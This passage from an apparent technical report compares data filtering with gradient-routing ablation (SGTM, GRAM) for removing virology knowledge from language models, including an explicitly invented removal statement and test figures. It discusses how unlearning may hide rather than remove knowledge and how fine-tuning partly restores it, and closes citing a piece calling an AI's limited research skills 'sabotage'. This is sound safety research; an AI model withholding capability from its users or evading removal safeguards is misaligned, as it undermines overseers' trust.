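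SGTM's confident retain pool avoids this effect by setting the removable parameters to zero. If all unmarked text went into that pool and nothing else connected the two sets of parameters, the shared parameters would learn exactly what they learn under filtering. The match with filtering would then be provable, but the removable parameters would not absorb knowledge from documents the labels missed, so a developer has to choose between the two.

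The half-labelled experiment by Roland and colleagues included both options. Deleting the LoRA adapters leaves a base model that never trained on the labelled special text, so this method meets the filtering claim by construction. GRAM doesn't meet the claim, but it removed far more knowledge of the special domains.

For GRAM and SGTM, a match with a filtered model can therefore mean only that the difference on certain tests was small compared with the variation between training runs.

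### What perfect labels would leave behind

Shilov and colleagues aim for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget data, so they do not expect SGTM to do better than a perfect filter. The concept claim is therefore the strongest claim such a method can support, and a model that satisfies it may still contain some knowledge of the concept.

One reason is that a model may infer removed facts from the data that remains. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that their retrained Wikipedia model could still predict some of the removed article's facts because it worked them out from knowledge shared across articles or from a closely related article. Similarly, if eight of a laboratory procedure's ten steps are ordinary cell biology, a capable model might work out the other two even if no virology documents remained in its training data.

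The developer could also count cell biology as forget data. If that added 50 million documents in the hypothetical corpus, the forget data would grow sixfold, and the ablated model would lose methods that vaccine researchers use every day. This can be a poor tradeoff, as in the Wikipedia experiment, where the strict filter removed hardly more biology knowledge than the weak one but left the model far worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

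Better labels may also make the model worse at related sciences. Even the weak filter did so slightly, which Shilov and colleagues attribute to the loss of biology text that helps a model learn those subjects. They expect a perfect filter to do more damage.

The capability claim is even harder to support, because a low test score has several possible explanations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in open models before and after unlearning. Most of the methods they tested on the cybersecurity part of WMDP appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Those methods edit a finished model, so the result does not apply directly to ablation, but it shows that a model can fail a test and still have the knowledge.

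### A removal statement for the invented corpus

A useful statement has enough detail for the reader to see which claim it supports. This example uses the invented corpus and invented test results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Concept | Virology, defined by a list of 50 subtopics. General immunology and epidemiology are not included. |
| Labels | The classifier marked 19.8 million of 10 billion documents. About half of a random sample of 400 marked documents taught virology. |
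| Audit | Experts read 150,000 random unmarked documents and found three that taught virology. The estimate is 200,000 missed documents, with a 95% upper limit of 516,000. |
| Training | Marked documents updated no shared parameters except the normalization weights. Auditors can inspect the code and logs. |
| Assumed leakage | 0.01 for 90% of the missed tokens and 1 for the other 10%, which we assume are in blind spots. This gives 22 million leaked tokens, or 56 million at the audit's upper limit. |
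| Tests | Experts who had not seen the labels wrote 100 questions per subtopic. The ablated model answered 31% correctly overall and at most 43% on any subtopic. The full model answered 58%, and guessing gives 25%. |
| Reference model | At a tenth of the size, an ablated model matched a filtered one. We did not train a filtered model at full size. |
| Attacker's budget | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of virology papers, 1% of the forget data, raised the score from 31% to 38%. |
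| Not claimed | That the model knows no virology, that it cannot infer or look up what we removed, or that it would resist a larger budget. |

The audit's upper limit is calculated from the three virology documents found in the sample. If the expected number in the sample were above about 7.75, the chance of finding three or fewer would be below 5%. Each sampled document represents about 66,500 in the corpus, so the limit for the corpus is about 7.75 times that number. The calculation assumes that the experts recognized every virology document they read.

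The training log supports the update claim, except for the normalization weights. The audit, leakage estimate and tests give some support to the concept claim, and the fine-tuning result limits the capability claim to one fine-tuning budget. The assumption about blind spots is the weakest part because nobody has measured it, and at the audit's upper limit it accounts for 52 million of the 56 million leaked tokens. If all the missed documents were in blind spots, the total would be 516 million tokens.

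The tests should use the finished model. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later stages such as instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation created in pretraining, and Ghosal and colleagues leave a similar question open for their method.

### Tiered access, open weights and takedowns

The statement fits tiered access best. The developer keeps the weights, so it can limit customers' fine-tuning to less than the tested budget, screen prompts and outputs, and withdraw the model if someone discovers a gap in the labels. Removal is then one of several safeguards, and a few million leaked tokens may be tolerable. The developer would also have to show that the full version is good enough at virology for the vetted users who need it.

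For an open-weight release, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before distribution. The statement provides much weaker support here, because nobody can enforce a fine-tuning budget or recall the weights. An attacker with 300 million tokens of papers exceeds the budget the developer tested, and could teach virology even to a perfectly filtered model. The statement could support a claim about how much training an attacker needs, but not a claim that the release is safe. Before releasing the weights, the developer should at least test larger budgets and train a smaller model with the labels for some subtopics withheld, to measure leakage from subtopics the labels miss.

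Most of the statement is irrelevant to a takedown request. The owner names the text, so the developer needs a list of the documents and their copies and doesn't have to audit a whole topic such as virology. The owner may want a model that never learned from the text, which is the filtering claim applied to that list. Retraining provides this, and SISA can provide it with less work. Strict routing doesn't, because the text can still affect the shared parameters indirectly. Ghosal and colleagues offer statistical evidence of a match with retraining if the request corresponds to a source defined in advance. Facts that a retrained model could infer can remain in the model. Guo and colleagues note that a weaker standard than certified removal may meet an owner's expectations in practice.

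### Use in production models

Anthropic had not used GRAM in production as of July 2026, and as of early December, no developer appears to have announced a production model trained with gradient routing. The October paper *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* is also a research study.

A recent remark by an Anthropic spokesperson does not show that the company used GRAM. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the spokesperson, who said in November that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. Data filtering or ordinary fine-tuning could also have limited those skills.
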